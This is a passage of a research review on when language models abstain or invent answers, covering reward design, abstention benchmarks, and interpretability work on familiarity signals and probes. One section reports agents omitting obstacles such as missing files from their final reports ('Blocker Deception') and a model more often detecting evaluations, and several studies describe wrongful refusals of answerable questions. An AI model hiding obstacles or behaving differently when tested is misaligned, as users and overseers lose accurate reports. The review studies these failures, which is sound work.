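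The number of training datasets may also matter. R-Tuning's multi-task models trained on five, while each TimeQA model trained on one. With five datasets, a cue that works in only one is less useful during training. But the ParaRel result came from training on ParaRel alone, so training on several datasets isn't necessary for transfer to new topics.

### The share of unanswerable questions in training

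The mix of training questions can affect whether a model learns to abstain at all. Unanswerable questions make up 12.4% of TimeQA's easier training set. Zhou and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with a set in which 50% of the questions were unanswerable. They tested both models on the same 2,866 questions, of which 322 have no answer.

| Unanswerable share in training | Correct abstentions | Wrongful abstentions | Exact matches |
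|---|---|---|---|
| 12.4% | 123 of 322 | 228 of 2,544 | 43.4% |
| 50% | 322 of 322 | 2,544 of 2,544 | 11.2% |

The second model abstained on every question, so its 11.2% score is the share of test questions for which "No Answer" is correct. The first model abstained on more than a third of the unanswerable questions, so Zhou and colleagues slightly overstate the contrast when they describe it as largely ignoring abstention.

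The reward explains why the balance matters. A correct "No Answer" earns 1. An answer to an answerable question earns up to 2, half of it for an exact match and half for overlap with the reference answer. Answering an unanswerable question or abstaining on an answerable one earns nothing. Let *q* be the share of unanswerable questions and *A* the model's average reward when it attempts an answerable one. Abstaining on everything then earns *q* per question, and answering everything earns (1 − *q*)*A*. Answering everything is the better of these two crude policies when

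*A* > *q*/(1 − *q*).

The model needs an average of only 0.14 when *q* is 12.4%, but it needs 1 when *q* is 50%, which means getting about half of the answerable questions exactly right. Before training, the model matched the reference answer on 8% of the test questions. At that accuracy, always abstaining on the balanced set scores far higher than always answering.

A model could do better than either crude policy. On the balanced set, always responding correctly would earn 1.5 per question, three times as much as always abstaining. But the model would have to learn to read the documents well, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that models learn the shortcut of constant abstention first. Che and colleagues' penalty for errors led to a similar collapse through a different mechanism.

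The TimeQA results don't support the idea that a model learns roughly how often to abstain and keeps to that rate elsewhere. The first model abstained on 12% of the TimeQA test questions, close to the share of unanswerable questions in training. But the reinforcement-learning model in the transfer test abstained on only 0.5% of the SQuAD questions, although half of them are unanswerable. Whatever cue prompted its abstentions on TimeQA was almost absent from SQuAD.

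### Training on problems that always have an answer

Developers now train many models to reason at length before they answer, often on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program can check. Nearly all of these problems have a solution, so *q* in the formula above is close to zero and a model gains nothing by abstaining. If the habit of always answering carries over, this training should reduce abstention on other kinds of questions.

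In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that abstention learned on one kind of question does carry over to others. They assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, covering unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. One question asks how much medicine to give a dog, and states the prescription in milligrams per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

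To isolate the effect of reasoning training, researchers compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from: DeepSeek's R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention recall was 24% lower on average after the reasoning training. It also fell on mathematics and science, the subjects the models had trained on. Some of these tests were ordinary problems with everything before the final question deleted. The reasoning models often made up the missing numbers and then solved the problem.

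When s1.1 could reason for up to 4,096 tokens (word pieces) instead of 512, its accuracy on answerable problems rose, but its abstention stayed the same on one set of mathematics problems and worsened on another. The reasoning often included expressions of doubt, such as a statement that the problem lacked a number, that were missing from the final answer.

A second comparison follows Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1, through post-training, using checkpoints its developers released after each stage. Abstention recall improved on most kinds of question during supervised fine-tuning and preference training, then fell during reinforcement learning on checkable problems. But recall on questions with missing context dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data contained few prompts of this type. In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues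 also found that abstention did not carry over to this kind of question.

The models in this benchmark date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the best current models. The paired comparisons remain more informative because the models in each pair share the same pretraining. These comparisons mainly measure recall, but most models' abstentions were precise, and a combined score that includes precision also fell. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models without a large loss of precision. The reasoning models therefore kept some ability to recognize unanswerable questions, although they used it less without the prompt.

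### Longer answers, and prompts without the instruction

Abstention can depend much more heavily on the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) report one experiment in which abstention seems to spread and another in which it disappears. They trained two models, Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, partly on short trivia and mathematics questions. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, a refusal 0.1 and an error 0, so answering had a higher expected reward than refusing whenever the chance of being correct was above 10%.

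The short-question results suggest that the model's caution adjusts to difficulty. On TriviaQA, which supplied some of the training questions, the trained Qwen model answered 45% correctly and 29% wrongly. On SimpleQA, which is harder and was not used in training, it answered 2% correctly and 13% wrongly. If the remaining responses were refusals, it declined about a quarter of the TriviaQA questions and 85% of the SimpleQA questions. The original model had answered 34% of TriviaQA and 3% of SimpleQA correctly, so the trained model refused more often on the set where the original knew less. Given the reward, the trained model still answered too often. It was right on only about 12% of the SimpleQA questions it attempted. That average is barely above the reward's 10% threshold for answering, so the model probably attempted many questions on which its chance of being right was below 10%.

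The caution also appeared in long answers. On FactScore, which checks each factual claim in a longer response, the trained Qwen model refused about 30% of the questions and MiMo about 20%. Wang and colleagues conclude that caution learned on short questions had generalized. This is hard to establish because the training also included long answers. A grading model checked every sentence of those answers, and its instructions classed disclaimers as sentences that need no factual support. A long-form refusal could therefore have earned the full reward for accuracy, so the models may have learned to refuse long-form questions directly. Training on short questions alone would show whether the caution generalizes to long answers.

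The test also counts a refusal with no claims as a correct response, so Qwen's rise from 5% to 44% on FactScore includes its refusals. Roughly 14% of its responses were long answers with every claim correct, which is still an improvement but a much smaller one.

In the other experiment, half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable. When the researchers removed the instruction from all the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

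This is some of the clearest evidence that abstention is learned as a surface template. The questions were just as unanswerable without the instruction, and the model had seen many prompts without it in training. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ability to refuse depends on the instruction, and they advise developers to include one in the system prompt.

Reinforcement learning can reward only responses that the model produces, which may help to explain such a complete failure. If the model almost never writes "I don't know" without the instruction, it is almost never rewarded for doing so, and half of the training prompts teach it almost nothing about refusing. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem, because the refusals are already in the examples. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

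The result also fits a model whose disclaimers depend on both permission to refuse and some sign that the question has no answer. When the instruction gives permission, that sign may still help the model decide which questions to refuse. Pan and colleagues' rankings of refusals stayed fairly stable across prompts, but all of those prompts permitted refusal, and without permission there may be no refusals to rank.

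### Do invented concepts stand in for rare ones?

Many of these tests use unanswerable questions because researchers can be sure of the right response. The results apply to questions whose answers a model doesn't know only if models behave similarly on both kinds. *PhantomBench* examines this with more than 60,000 invented terms and names. It recombines parts of real terms and names, producing "pericline circuit" or a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human", and keeps only the combinations that never appear in a very large collection of web text and other documents.

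Each invented concept appears in several questions, some of which ask whether it exists while others assume that it does. The table shows how often five models gave information about invented terms instead of abstaining.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 2% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 33% | 21% | 19% |
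| gpt-oss-20b (low reasoning) | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |

A model's knowledge of a term is the same in every column, so the differences between columns come from the question. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b almost always recognized that a term did not exist when the question raised that possibility, but it usually supplied a place of origin when asked for one. A model can build a plausible definition from the parts of a term, but those parts give no hint of a date. That may be why Gemini 2.5 Pro invented meanings far more often than dates. For invented names of events and works, it made up answers 29% to 36% of the time on all four questions.

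The benchmark then adds real concepts, both rare ones that appear at most 15 times in the text collection and common ones that appear at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention on invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with abstention on rare concepts and at 0.322 with abstention on common ones. If general reluctance to answer fully explained the pattern, the two correlations should have been closer. *PhantomBench* concludes that invented concepts can serve as a proxy for rare ones.

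The correlation supports some transfer between unanswerable and unknown questions, but a model that abstains whenever it sees an unfamiliar name would also treat invented and rare concepts alike. The correlation is based on how often models abstain, without checking whether they could have answered. A model that abstains on a rare disease it can describe correctly is over-refusing, but this raises the correlation just as a justified abstention does. The comparison also leaves out obscure facts about famous people and places, where abstaining only on unfamiliar names would fail.

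Some models also show signs of a general tendency to abstain. Llama 3.1 8B and two of the Qwen models abstained most on invented concepts, but also abstained more than most other models on common ones.

The benchmark's results on reasoning partly agree with those of Kirichenko and colleagues. The two reasoning models it tested usually invented more than the ordinary models did, except on direct questions about existence. But when gpt-oss-20b moved from low to medium reasoning, its rate of invented meanings fell from 55% to 41%. These figures exclude some longer attempts that ran out of space before reaching an answer, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. The drop is still a reason to doubt that longer reasoning in itself reduces abstention, and a likelier cause is training on problems that always have an answer.

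A model that abstains on the main question can still make false claims in the rest of its response. The researchers closely read 64 responses that abstained. Of these, 23 made specific claims about related concepts, and 11 of those 23 contained false or invented information. For example, a model can correctly decline to define a made-up disease and then suggest a similar one that doesn't exist either.

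### Obstacles that agents do not report

Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a file system or a web browser, can lack information they need without being asked about it. Suppose a user asks for a summary of five sales reports, and one of the files is missing. An honest agent summarizes the other four and says that the fifth is missing. The user never asked whether all the files were there, so the agent has to raise the problem itself.

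OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) shows that this remains difficult for some of the most capable models. On most alignment tests, the two new models scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports this problem under the heading "Blocker Deception".

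Weak recall cannot explain these omissions. When an agent tries to open a file that isn't there, it normally gets an error message, so it doesn't have to rely on memory to know that something is missing. It then leaves this out of its final report, much as s1.1 expressed doubts in its reasoning but left them out of its answers.

OpenAI reports that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce how often the GPT-6.2 models fail to report obstacles. The models can evidently report them, but need an instruction to do so consistently. Wang and colleagues' small model also depended on an instruction, and did not refuse at all without one.

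Rates measured in tests may not match those in ordinary use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated. If a model is more careful when it detects a test, it could fail to mention obstacles more often in real use than in OpenAI's tests.

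## Do models carry an internal signal of what they do not know?

An agent that fails to report a missing file has received an error message. But when a model invents an answer to a question, its response doesn't show whether it had a similar sign that something was wrong. Researchers look for such a sign in the numbers a model computes before it writes an answer.

### Activations, directions and features

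A model divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called the token's activations. These also include information from earlier tokens, so the activations at the last token of "Michael Jordan" can contain information about the whole name.

A list of 2,000 numbers marks a point in a 2,000-dimensional space, and researchers look for directions in that space that correspond to a property. If familiar names usually lie further along a direction than unfamiliar ones, that direction carries information about familiarity. Researchers can find such a direction by subtracting the average activations for unfamiliar names from the average for familiar ones, or by training a probe on labeled examples.

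Both methods find only the property that the researcher chose to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns thousands of directions without labels. It approximates a token's activations **x** as a weighted sum of directions:

**x** ≈ **b** + *a*₁**d**₁ + *a*₂**d**₂ + …

Here **b** is a constant, each **d** is a learned direction, and each *a* is that direction's weight on this token. Training penalizes approximation errors and the number of nonzero weights, so only a few directions have a weight above zero on any one token. Researchers call each direction a feature and say it "fires" when its weight is above zero. Many features fire on text that has something recognizable in common.

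Researchers can also change the activations while the model runs. In steering, they add a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations and see how the response changes.

### Features that fire on unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for signs of missing knowledge in Google's Gemma 2 models:

1. They collected nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts.
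2. The model completed sentences about each one, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They labeled an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.
3. For each feature, they calculated the share of unknown entities on which it fired at the last token of the name, minus the same share for known entities. A feature that fires on 80% of unknown films and 10% of known ones would score 0.7 for films.
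4. They took each feature's lowest score across the four types of entity, and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. They chose a feature for known entities in the same way, with the subtraction reversed.

The last step rules out features that respond only to obscure basketball players. In Gemma 2 2B, the chosen unknown-entity feature fires on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", while the known-entity feature fires on the real titles. The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the model's middle layers.

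Because the labels come from the model's own answers, the features should reflect what this model has learned. As a further check, Ferrando and colleagues used the titles of 283 songs released after the models' cutoffs, and included Meta's Llama 3.1 8B:

| Model | Known-entity feature fires | Unknown-entity feature fires |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 76% |

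The features respond to the title, so a model can carry a signal that a recent song is unfamiliar without comparing dates. But in both Gemma models, the unknown-entity feature fails to fire on almost half of the songs, perhaps because many titles reuse familiar words. A cutoff warning that depended on this feature alone would miss those songs.

The features might only measure how predictable a name is, since the words of a famous title follow one another in many documents. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text and found almost no correlation between the features and the probability the model gave each token. For the known-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the feature fires on only 0.6% of tokens, which keeps any correlation low. If we treat the feature as either on or off, its correlation of 0.067 means that the tokens it fires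 on are nearly 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the rest. The unknown-entity feature has a correlation of zero, so predictability is a poor explanation for it.

### What steering shows

To test whether the features affect abstention, Ferrando and colleagues put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The model normally declined some of them, but it declined almost all of them when they added the unknown-entity direction to its activations. It then also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing the direction from the model's weights greatly reduced its refusals. Adding the known-entity direction lowered the overall refusal rate only slightly, but it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the two larger models, and in Llama the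 known-entity direction did not reduce refusals.

The sparse autoencoders learned these features from the base model, which is the model before chat training. Ferrando and colleagues infer that fine-tuning reused a familiarity signal from pretraining. This would help explain why R-Tuning's refusals carried over to topics its training never covered, because the model would only have to connect "I am unsure" to a signal that already worked for many kinds of names.

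But steering may also make the model less able to recall facts about an entity, in which case some of its refusals could be justified. In Gemma 2 2B, certain attention heads, which move information between tokens, retrieve facts about an entity from the activations at its name. These heads draw less on the name when the entity is unknown. Steering by adding the unknown-entity direction has the same effect even for known entities.

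The steering was also very strong, with an added direction about twice as large as the activations. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the experiment on 400 questions about unknown entities, and abstention rose from 33% to 79%. They then changed the activations only at the last token of the entity's name and compared two values of the unknown-entity feature. Setting the feature near the top of its normal range raised abstention by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Setting it to the value reached in the original steering, which is higher than any it takes without steering, raised abstention by 12 points.

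Their main test swaps values between matched questions. Suppose a model abstains on 10% of questions about known entities and 50% of questions about unknown ones, a gap of 40 points. The researchers copy the feature's value from each unknown question into its known partner. If abstention on the known questions rises from 10% to 20%, copying has reproduced 10 of the 40 points, or 25% of the gap. They also copy values in the other direction, to see how much of the gap disappears. Alongside the two published features, they tested a direction calculated from the difference between average activations:

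| Model and signal | Actual gap | Reproduced by copying in the "unknown" value | Removed by copying in the "known" value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, unknown-entity feature | 28 points | 12% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, known-entity feature | 28 points | 5% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 2B, average difference | 28 points | 27% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, average difference | 45 points | 89% | 7% |

None of the four effects of the published features is clearly different from zero. The average-difference directions have much larger effects, so normal differences in familiarity influence abstention. In Llama, copying the "unknown" value into a question about a known entity produces almost the usual rate of abstention. Copying the "known" value into a question about an unknown entity changes little, possibly because other parts of the model carry the same information and make up for the change.

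The near-total refusal in the original experiment therefore shows what the feature can do under extreme conditions, not how the model normally decides. Che and Li edited one layer at one token, so their small effects don't rule out a mechanism spread over many features, layers and tokens. They also cite a replication on a Qwen model in which steering a single feature did not improve calibration.

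### A default response that familiar names suppress

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's commercial assistant Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a substitute for part of the model, made of 30 million features that are easier to interpret. They then traced which features raised or lowered the activity of others on a particular prompt, and tested the result by changing those features in the real model.

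Claude answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it apologizes and says it cannot find a record of such a sports figure. Without the chat format, the model continues the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", a reasonable guess for a program that predicts text.

The tracing suggests that the model abstains by default in a chat. Features that are active in nearly any conversation between a user and an assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features, and features for unfamiliar names activate that group further. When the question names Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the features that favor naming a sport then determine the response.

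The results of the interventions mostly fit this account. When Lindsey and colleagues increased the known-answer features on the Batkin question, Claude named an apparently random sport, or sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan question, Claude sometimes gave an uncertain response such as "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question was not enough to make Claude refuse. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, as in the Gemma experiments. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have identified only part of the mechanism.

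These are also selected examples from one model released in 2024. The researchers estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. The study therefore shows that such a mechanism can exist in a commercial assistant, but not how often it determines the response or whether current models have it.

### Recognizing a name and knowing a fact

If familiarity suppresses abstention, a model should be most likely to invent answers when it recognizes a name but doesn't know the requested fact. Lindsey and colleagues found an example when they asked Claude for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, Claude said it could not confidently name one.

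Several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan question were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed them substantially, the "can't answer" features became more active and Claude eventually declined to answer. The original signal correctly indicated that Karpathy was familiar, but familiarity is little evidence of whether the model could name one of his papers. The chatbot that invented dissertation titles for Adam Tauman Kalai may have failed for a similar reason.

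Ferrando and colleagues' method could not have found a feature for this kind of gap. In "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", the words that specify the requested fact come after the title. A model's activations at one token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so a feature at the end of the title cannot reflect which fact is requested. The method also counts a film as known if the model gets its director and genre right but its running time wrong. The researchers discarded entities about which the model got only one fact right, though these are the entities a model is especially likely to recognize by name without knowing much about them.

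Che and Li's experiment with alternative names separates recognition from recall more directly. It used 500 pairs of names for the same thing, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F" for a video game. Gemma 2 2B was 11 percentage points more accurate when the question used the common name. Copying all the activations at the end of the common name into the question with the rare name closed almost all of the gap. Copying only the value of the known-entity feature closed none of it. The feature is active when the name is familiar, but its normal value doesn't supply the facts or make them easier to retrieve.

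*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the Claude experiments. It says that the mechanism that checks whether an entity is familiar appears to be separate from the one that retrieves information about it. A model can therefore report on its knowledge without examining it. Similarly, a person might recognize an author's name and wrongly expect to remember the title of one of their books.

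There is some evidence of a signal closer to the requested fact. Ferrando and colleagues ran a second search on an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, and read the activations after the end of the question. They kept only questions the model had answered and looked for features whose average activity differed between right and wrong answers. The best feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it fires on sentences about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

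By then the model has read the whole question, so the feature can reflect the requested fact as well as the name. However, many of the wrong answers are about unknown entities, so unfamiliar names may account for part of the 0.73 AUROC. At that score, the feature also fails to separate many wrong answers from correct ones. A confident but mistaken association, such as the one between Karpathy and the ImageNet paper, may be especially hard to distinguish from correct recall.

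### A signal without a habit of using it

If pretraining produces the familiarity signal, models should have it before they learn to give disclaimers. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) tested this on Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and no chat training. The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who described conversation as cooperative, with speakers trying to be both informative and truthful. A speaker who isn't sure where the cyclist Allan Peiper was born can retreat from "Victoria" to "Australia", or to "his hometown". Each answer is less informative than the one before but more likely to be true.

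To do this, a model needs to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones and to control how specific its answer is. Srinivas and colleagues looked for both abilities in the activations. They took facts about people, companies, products and skills, and had another model replace the real names with invented ones. Pythia's training data is public, so they could count how often a sample of the names appeared in it. Depending on the kind of fact, the median real name appeared 112 to 1,989 times, while the median invented name appeared at most twice.

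A probe at the last token of the name distinguished real names from invented ones with an AUROC above 0.9 in models with more than 2 billion parameters. The signal was strongest just before the middle layers, roughly where Ferrando and colleagues found theirs. A second probe, at the token just before the answer, predicted whether the model would give a specific answer or a general one. It did no better than chance in the early layers but became accurate in the later ones.

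The models did not use the first signal to adjust their answers, and overwhelmingly gave specific answers whether the name was real or invented. Srinivas and colleagues also supplied complete answers and compared their probabilities under each model, to check whether an unlucky first word had committed the models to a specific answer. The larger models still preferred a wrong specific answer to a correct general one. The smallest models preferred general answers, perhaps because they had learned fewer rare names. Giving the models more context strengthened the preference for specific answers, even when the name was invented.

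This is good evidence that pretraining alone can produce a familiarity signal, but weak evidence about how assistants behave. A Pythia model predicts how a document will continue, and documents usually name a place after "was born in". "His hometown" would therefore often be a wrong prediction, even if a careful speaker would prefer it. The probe is also trained to predict whether a name appeared in the training data, which doesn't establish whether the model learned the fact in question. Part of the probe's accuracy could come from stylistic differences between real and machine-made names, although the researchers asked for substitutes that suggested similar backgrounds.

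Some of the models compared in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* often refuse to describe little-known people, while the others never refuse and always write a confident biography. Training probably accounts for much of this difference. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) found that steering can suppress abstention as easily as it can induce it. So even when a model has a familiarity signal, its developers, or anyone who can edit its activations, can change its tendency to abstain.

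### Signals for unanswerable questions

Familiarity with the names in a question is of little use when the question has no answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for a signal other than familiarity in ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used questions with no definite answer, passages that lack the requested information, and multi-step questions with one supporting document removed.

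Before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a score. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that could begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among those that could begin a disclaimer. If this margin is positive, the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or disclaimed in 97.6% of cases. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81.

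They then traced the margin to a small set of the model's components, typically about 5%. The components that favor answering tend to act in earlier layers, and those that favor abstention tend to act later, often too weakly to reverse the existing tendency to answer. Strengthening the abstention components by up to three times reduced wrongful answers to unanswerable questions from 30% to 20%, but it increased wrongful abstentions on answerable ones from 32% to 42%. The models mostly just abstained more often and did not get much better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

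However, the individual components contained more information than their sum. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the components' separate contributions, which reduced wrongful abstentions to 13% and raised overall accuracy by 12 points. A similar classifier also improved accuracy in two models with 27 and 35 billion parameters. The models therefore have information about which questions are answerable that they don't fully use when choosing whether to answer.

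These results would matter more for general uncertainty awareness if one signal covered every kind of unanswerable question. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) tested whether one does, using six models of 8 to 31 billion parameters. They trained probes on one set of questions, then applied them to other sets without adjustment. The sets cover mathematics problems with a missing quantity, questions about passages that don't contain the answer, and "known unknowns" such as whether people invented mathematics or discovered it.

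| Training questions | Test questions | AUROC across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with missing information | A different mathematics set | 0.77–0.97 |
| Passages without the answer | A different passage set | 0.77–0.90 |
| Known unknowns (SelfAware) | Mathematics with missing information (SUM) | 0.46–0.57 |

A probe transfers well to new questions that are unanswerable for the same reason. Transfer between math questions and questions about passages depends heavily on the layer, ranging from worse than chance to 0.94. Similarly, abstention training on TimeQA carried over to another reading test but hardly at all to multiple-choice questions.

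Wording could partly explain why known unknowns seem to have a separate signal in the last row. A classifier that only counts words reaches an AUROC of 0.94 on SelfAware and on KUQ, a similar set, because the answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources. When Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the activations that word counts could predict, transfer from SelfAware to SUM improved to between 0.53 and 0.80, so they leave open whether the signal is separate. The problem also affects Nguyen and colleagues' results, because KUQ is one of their three sets. It is less of a concern for the other two, which are based on passages and documents.

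Even when the signal carries over to a new kind of question, its scale may change. Kamiński and colleagues used probes trained on other kinds of question to decide when two of the models should abstain. With one fixed threshold, the models abstained on 94% to 99% of the mathematics problems and on none of the SQuAD questions. Within each set, the probes usually still ranked unanswerable questions above answerable ones. A score that means "probably unanswerable" for a question about a passage may therefore not mean that for a mathematics problem, and a model that relied on the score would need a different threshold for each.

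### Information that arrives over several turns

In conversation, a question can start out unanswerable and become answerable as the user supplies details. Kamiński and colleagues built 423 conversations in which the user reveals the requirements of a task one at a time, and labeled each turn by whether the model had enough information yet.

Probes trained on single questions failed on conversations. In the middle and later layers of three of the four models tested, their AUROC was between 0.20 and 0.55, so they were often worse than guessing. They typically classified the task as answerable one or two turns too early. Probes trained on conversations reached about 0.93, but a classifier that only counted words in the user's messages reached 0.91. When the researchers compared only turns at the same position in a conversation, these probes and the word-count classifier did about equally well.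 The activations contain information about whether the task is answerable, but the probes may be detecting little more than the wording of the messages.

The researchers also used the conversation probe to decide when a model should ask a clarifying question, and a simulated user supplied the missing details. Between 74% and 88% of the questions came when information was missing, compared with 54% to 58% for questions asked at random times. Compared with the models' ordinary behavior, using the probe improved the final answers in two of the four models, made no clear difference in one and made them worse in Qwen3.5-9B, which completed 76% of the tasks without the probe and 69% with it. When the researchers told Qwen exactly when information was missing, it still completed only 72%.

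## Why does training connect the signal to words only in part?

Nguyen and colleagues and Srinivas and colleagues both found that a model can carry a signal of missing knowledge that its answers only partly reflect. Incentives explain part of this, since training that doesn't reward abstaining doesn't teach a model when to abstain. But models trained to abstain, with R-Tuning and later methods, still answer many questions wrongly and refuse many that they can answer. Researchers have proposed several explanations, each predicting a different kind of failure.

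### The easiest cue that fits

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 1,000 questions about people. The model can answer 500 of them, all about famous people, and these keep their correct answers as targets. It gets the other 500 wrong, all about obscure people, and these get the target "I don't know". Two rules fit the examples equally well:

- **Name rule:** refuse if the name is unfamiliar.
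- **Recall rule:** refuse if recall of the requested fact is weak.

A user then asks where a famous actor was born, and the model recalls the wrong city. A model following the name rule gives that answer without hedging because the actor's name is familiar, whereas one following the recall rule might abstain. The training set doesn't favor the recall rule, and the name rule is probably easier to learn because pretraining already provides a strong familiarity signal.

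A few counterexamples would help only a little. Suppose 25 of the 500 refused questions are about famous people. Under the name rule, the best the model can do is give "I don't know" a probability of 25/525, or 4.8%, after every question about a famous person. Its average loss on the choice between answering and refusing is then

[25 × −ln(0.048) + 500 × −ln(0.952)] / 1,000 ≈ 0.10.

A model that refuses half of the questions at random has a loss of 0.69, and a perfect model has 0. The name rule therefore achieves about 85% of the possible reduction, and only the remaining 15% depends on checking the fact as well as the name.

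In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested how a model learns to respond to questions outside its knowledge. They proposed that when fine-tuning examples are unfamiliar, the model cannot work out the right response to each one, so it learns a single "blind guess" for all of them. This guess is the response with the lowest average loss on those examples.

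To test this, researchers trained three versions of Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA. The first learned the correct answer to every question. The second learned to say "I don't know" to questions the pretrained model tended to get wrong. The third learned to say it to the same number of questions, chosen at random. As the test questions became less familiar, the version without refusals gave more wrong answers, and the version trained to refuse unfamiliar questions refused more often. The version trained on random refusals refused at about the same rate throughout.

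Reinforcement learning produced a similar pattern. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when it lost 3 points for either an abstention or an error, but abstained when it lost no points for abstaining.

These results count against the idea that training merely makes a refusal phrase more common, because the same number of refusals had very different effects depending on which questions they were paired with. But Kang and colleagues measured familiarity by how often the pretrained model got a question wrong. A trivia question about an obscure person usually has both an unfamiliar name and an answer the model can't recall, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the model learned the name rule or the recall rule.

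Some cues to whether a model will answer correctly are in the question itself. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tried to predict from the question alone whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. They passed each question through a separate text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters and trained a classifier on the output. It reached an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets. The encoder is too small to hold many facts, so the classifier must depend mainly on features such as topic and question type. In ParaRel, for example, Llama gets most questions right on some topics and most wrong on others. The form of a question also matters, since a guess between two options is right half the time.

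Seo and colleagues then divided ParaRel again so that the test topics did not appear in training:

| Predictor of Llama's correctness | Same topics in training and test | New topics in test |
|---|---|---|
| Small encoder, using only the question | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Probe on Llama's own activations | 0.89 | 0.70 |

On the same dataset, the AUROC of R-Tuning's refusals fell from 0.84 on trained topics to 0.73 on new ones. The comparison with the small encoder is rough, because the models and data splits differ and a yes-or-no refusal contains less information than a graded score. Still, a model that had learned only which topics it was bad at could have done about as well as R-Tuning on familiar topics. R-Tuning did much better than the small encoder on new topics, so its refusals must also have depended on something inside the model.

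An and colleagues tested two models with seven methods each. In all 14 cases, the model abstained more often on questions about invented entities than on questions with false premises about familiar things, which fits the name rule. They suggest that familiar subjects create an illusion of knowledge. However, their test counts only abstentions, and a model can also respond well to a false premise by correcting it.

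### Errors that come from recall

Under the name rule, a model misses errors about famous people because it uses the wrong signal. A better signal may not be available for some of these errors, according to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares two ways a model can get a birthplace wrong. A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston might complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". It might complete the same sentence about Barack Obama with "Chicago". Obama was born in Honolulu, but many texts mention him together with Chicago, so the model has learned a strong association between them. The paper calls the Portland error "unassociated" and the Chicago error "associated".

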